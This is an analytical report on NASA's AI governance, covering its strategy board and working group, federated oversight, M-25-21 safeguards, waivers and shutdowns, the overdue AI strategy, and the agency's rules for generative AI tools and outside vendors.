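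The lower tier is the AI Strategic Working Group, made up of staff whom NASA selects for their knowledge of how the agency uses AI. The group drafts and maintains AI policies, develops the inventory, suggests topics for the board and makes recommendations to the Chief AI Officer. NASA also asked it to design the process for reviewing risk assessments and waivers. The group is also supposed to advocate for NASA's AI plans and remove barriers to adoption, so, like the Chief AI Officer, it both helps govern AI and promotes it. The group is still active, and NASA notes on its inventory page that it sought the group's input for the latest list.

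### Changes since the charter

The charter cites Biden's Executive Order 14110 as one of its authorities, although Trump had revoked that order eight days before the charter took effect. It also cites M-24-10, which OMB replaced with M-25-21 about nine weeks later. The board still had a legal basis because the charter also cites NASA's founding statute and the 2020 executive order. M-25-21 requires large agencies to have an AI board chaired at the deputy secretary level, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Agencies can use an existing board, and NASA's needed little change to qualify.

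The board's membership changed more. On March 10, 2025, NASA announced that it had closed the Office of the Chief Scientist and the Office of Technology, Policy, and Strategy, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NASA Eliminates Office of the Chief Scientist, Other Departments* (2025). These were the board's only two policy advisors. The NASA Office of Inspector General noted that their heads had also been NASA's responsible AI officials under a 2022 plan. The board therefore lost the offices with the longest experience of that job. A third member, the Office of Diversity and Equal Opportunity, lost its diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility branch, according to Scientific American's *NASA Begins Mass Firings ahead of Trump Team’s Deadline*.

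NASA does not seem to have revised the charter in response. In late April 2026, NASA still listed it online with its original date and Salvagnini as the contact, about six months after he began to leave. The same list includes a November 2025 instruction on divesting or transferring the Chief Scientist's functions, so another office may have taken over that seat.

The Senate confirmed Matt Anderson as Deputy Administrator in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. If that post becomes vacant, the charter would seem to make the Chief AI Officer the decision-maker, who could then both propose and approve a policy. The charter calls for a review after two years, in January 2027. By then, the Data and AI Governance Board that Anderson announced in September 2026 may have replaced the AI Strategy Board.

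### Federated governance

Salvagnini used the term "federated governance" for letting each mission organization tailor its own oversight within common conditions. He told Federal News Network that science data, wind tunnel results, personnel records and contracts need different handling, and that AI is used differently in those fields. His examples of common conditions were the training an employee should complete before using generative AI and the tests a system should pass before deployment.

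He told Aerospace America that nobody at headquarters could know the details of every kind of data or AI at NASA. Each organization would therefore have leaders to represent it, while lawyers and specialists in privacy and security would cover the whole agency.

NASA first adopted this model in its rules for data. A December 2024 directive required every center and major organization to appoint a senior data official, who appoints stewards to manage the data day to day (NASA, 2024). Organizations may create their own data boards. Disputes they cannot settle go to an agency-level board, where the chief data officer decides.

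Neither NASA's AI compliance plan nor the board's charter requires each organization to appoint an AI official or describes how a local AI board would work. Some offices have written their own AI rules anyway. NASA's medical office, for example, issued guidance on AI for research on human subjects. NASA's *Guidance* (2025) takes its definition of AI from federal law. This is roughly what Salvagnini had in mind, with offices sharing a definition of AI and writing their own rules.

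The inspector general had warned about a similar arrangement in May 2023, a month before Salvagnini joined NASA. The auditors said the agency's management of information technology was fragmented, with "numerous separate lines of authority," and that this exposed NASA to more risk from cyberattacks than necessary. The auditors concluded that NASA's AI shared this risk because the agency managed it through the same lines of authority and had no way of marking which systems contained AI. NASA officials had assumed that the existing processes in engineering, science and information technology were adequate.

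Some attacks on AI are unlike those on ordinary software. The auditors described how attackers can plant misleading patterns in the data a model learns from, copy the model itself, or make tiny changes to an input. Such changes caused one image recognition program to identify a hall at Georgetown University as a triceratops.

If five NASA centers use an image model and someone discovers a way to fool it, each center can best judge how much the flaw matters to its work. But someone has to know which centers use the model, warn them, and make sure they act. A federated system can do this if headquarters keeps good records and has real authority over the centers. Without those, it has the weakness the inspector general described.

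Salvagnini's office was working on the records and on shared tools. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NASA Transforms Agency Culture to Harness AI for Next-Generation Space Missions*, his deputy for AI, Krista Kinnard, described the consolidation of AI infrastructure across NASA's ten centers. Shared infrastructure would make a flaw easier to find and fix, even if each center kept its own rules. Salvagnini's slides *Project Management and AI*, dated September 18, 2025, still listed an updated AI registry and a federated data framework among the things his office planned to deliver.

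### The safeguards for a risky use

One of the projects on those slides is a digital assistant that uses AI to help a crew's medical officer assess and treat astronauts in space. NASA has not said publicly whether it considers the assistant high-impact. Under M-25-21, OMB would presume it to be high-impact if its output were a principal basis for a diagnosis.

Before a crew relied on the assistant, NASA would have to test it under realistic conditions and plan how to reduce the risks. If a vendor kept the model's workings secret, NASA could test the model by asking it questions and checking the answers.

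NASA would also have to write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its expected benefit compared with existing methods, the quality of its data, its cost, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The section on data might be difficult to write, since few people have ever fallen ill in space. An employee who had not worked on the assistant would review the assessment, and the official accepting the risk would see the reviewer's comments and sign.

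Once the assistant was in use, NASA would have to monitor it for problems, train the crew to interpret its advice, and provide suitable human oversight. The assistant would need a fail-safe where practicable. Where appropriate, astronauts would need a way to give feedback and have a person promptly review a decision that harmed them.

A pilot project can skip these steps if the Chief AI Officer certifies it. Participants should be able to opt in or out where possible, and NASA must still apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB requires a pilot to be limited in scale and duration but sets no maximum for either. This exemption could cover much of NASA's AI, because most of the uses on its list are in the pilot stage or earlier.

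### Waivers and shutdowns

For any risky use that lacked a required safeguard, NASA planned in 2024 to consider helping the team comply by a series of deadlines, studying how retiring the AI would affect the mission, or granting a waiver.

The people responsible for the AI use would write the waiver request with AI leaders and safety specialists. A separate group would review the request, and then the Chief AI Officer would review it and act on it with officials such as the Chief Engineer. If none of this worked, NASA could order the team to stop using the AI, and the question could go as high as the Deputy Administrator.

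| | NASA's 2024 plan | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| If a use lacks a safeguard | Set deadlines for compliance, consider retirement, or grant a waiver | Grant a waiver or safely stop the use |
| Who reviews a waiver | A separate team, the Chief AI Officer, and safety or engineering officials | The Chief AI Officer, with other relevant officials |
| After a waiver | The Chief AI Officer's team tracks it | Yearly recertification, a report to OMB within 30 days, and a public summary |
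| Stopping a use | A last resort | Mandatory if it does not comply and has no waiver |

NASA's plan has stricter rules than OMB's for who approves a waiver. OMB's M-25-21 requires an independent review of the impact assessment, but not of the waiver. NASA's plan brings a second team and the technical authorities into the waiver decision, which makes it harder for an AI advocate to excuse a favored project.

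The plan is weaker on what happens afterwards. It does not mention yearly recertification, reports to OMB or public summaries. M-24-10 already required all three, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), and NASA did promise to follow M-24-10 in general.

The grounds for a waiver are narrow and stayed the same in 2025. The Chief AI Officer must find, after a written risk assessment, that a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Expense or inconvenience would not normally be enough. For the medical assistant, NASA might argue that routine testing during a flight would tie up a computer the crew could need in an emergency.

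Agencies have disclosed very little about how they use waivers. In autumn 2025, FedScoop found compliance plans from about 20 agencies, none of which reported approving a waiver. Four agencies confirmed they had identified no uses that needed one.

The two sets of rules differ most over shutdowns. Since April 3, 2026, a high-impact use has had to meet every required safeguard, have a waiver, or stop. A list of deadlines is no longer enough to keep it running. NASA was sensibly reluctant, because suddenly switching off software that a spacecraft depends on could be more dangerous than leaving it on. OMB accounts for that risk by telling agencies to discontinue a use "safely," and NASA could seek a waiver while it prepared a replacement.

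### The missing plan and strategy

M-25-21 gave NASA until September 30, 2025 to publish a new compliance plan and an AI strategy. NASA has apparently published neither. When FedScoop looked for the documents that autumn, NASA was among the agencies that had not produced both, and NASA mentioned the government shutdown in its reply. The shutdown began on October 1, so it can explain further delay but not why NASA missed the deadline. As of June 2026, a list of agencies' strategies and plans kept by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, had no entry for NASA.

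The strategy was late even by the schedule in NASA's 2024 plan, which set a deadline of March 2025. Waiting was reasonable then, because Trump had revoked Biden's order in January and OMB was rewriting its memorandum. But after OMB issued the new rules in April, NASA had almost six months to meet them.

NASA had at least an outline of an AI strategy. Salvagnini discussed its development in an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *How NASA's AI Plan Boosts Government Efficiency*. In his September 2025 slides, he gave the strategy three goals: helping the workforce make full use of AI, extending AI across NASA's missions, and bringing AI into operations quickly and securely. The slides include the phrase "responsible governance" but no explanation of how NASA would manage a risky use. They also lack the assessment of NASA's current AI maturity that OMB requires in a strategy. NASA refers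 to "NASA's AI strategy" in Murphy's biography, which suggests that a fuller version exists inside the agency.

This leaves the September 2024 plan as the best public description of NASA's process, although it uses risk categories that no longer exist.

### Generative AI and outside vendors

For AI in spacecraft and science, Salvagnini relied on NASA's existing engineering tests and peer review. He told Aerospace America that NASA also had an established process for approving software on its network, and that new federal guidance on AI risk fit well with it.

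However, he thought NASA needed ways to understand why a model produced a given answer and to detect "model drift," in which a model becomes less reliable over time. His confidence in NASA's existing checks was similar to the view that the inspector general had questioned a year earlier, but the auditors were mainly concerned about cyberattacks, while he mostly discussed whether the AI worked.

Chatbots worried Salvagnini more because their everyday use doesn't go through engineering tests or peer review. He told Federal News Network that he had tested a colleague's prototype with deliberately broad questions, and it gave narrow answers that left things out. He also worried that image generators might draw on copyrighted work or put the wrong number of stripes on an astronaut's American flag.

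Salvagnini compared the training he wanted for staff to their yearly lessons on recognizing phishing emails. The "Summer of AI" campaign reached nearly 4,000 people in 90 days in 2024, according to NASA. That is equal to a little over a fifth of its 18,000 employees, although some of those reached may have been contractors. NASA did not report what they learned or whether they changed how they worked.

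Because employees remained accountable for work they did with AI, they had to choose a suitable tool, understand at least roughly how it reached its answer, and check that the answer was right. Accountability discourages people from blaming the software, but it does not give them the knowledge to find a mistake. Salvagnini noticed the prototype's omissions because he already knew what a complete answer should include. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is much less likely to notice what is missing.

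NASA also worked on the protected tools that Salvagnini wanted for staff. In 2024, it planned to offer several cloud-based AI services during the next fiscal year, budget permitting. By September 2025, it had a list of approved generative AI tools, including the assistant ChatGSFC, and expected the full version of Microsoft's Copilot in October. These tools address the risk of leaking data but can still give wrong answers, and Salvagnini told project managers in his slides to "always fact check."

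NASA's *Policy on Use of Authentic, Human-created and Artificial Intelligence-Generated Media* (2025) required staff to label and watermark AI-generated images, audio and video in scientific publications or public materials, and required an expert to check them for accuracy. An expert who generated an image could also review it, which weakens the check. The policy made the Chief AI Officer responsible for enforcement and for the list of approved tools. It took effect on September 15, 2025, and was due to expire a year later.

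Salvagnini described a "trust but verify" approach for contractors who build systems for NASA. The contractors would run their own tests, and NASA would have to be satisfied with the results. He wanted them to be open about both the AI and how they had prepared for the tests.

This is harder with office software, where a vendor can add AI features in an update after NASA has approved the product. OMB requires agencies to plan to reassess high-impact AI after a significant change, but most office tools are not high-impact, so NASA has to rely on its own approval process. In 2024 it was already working to speed up that process for AI upgrades to common software. A year later, Salvagnini's goals included faster approvals and a growing list of approved products. Meeting those goals would leave reviewers less time for the checks he had wanted on vendors' claims.
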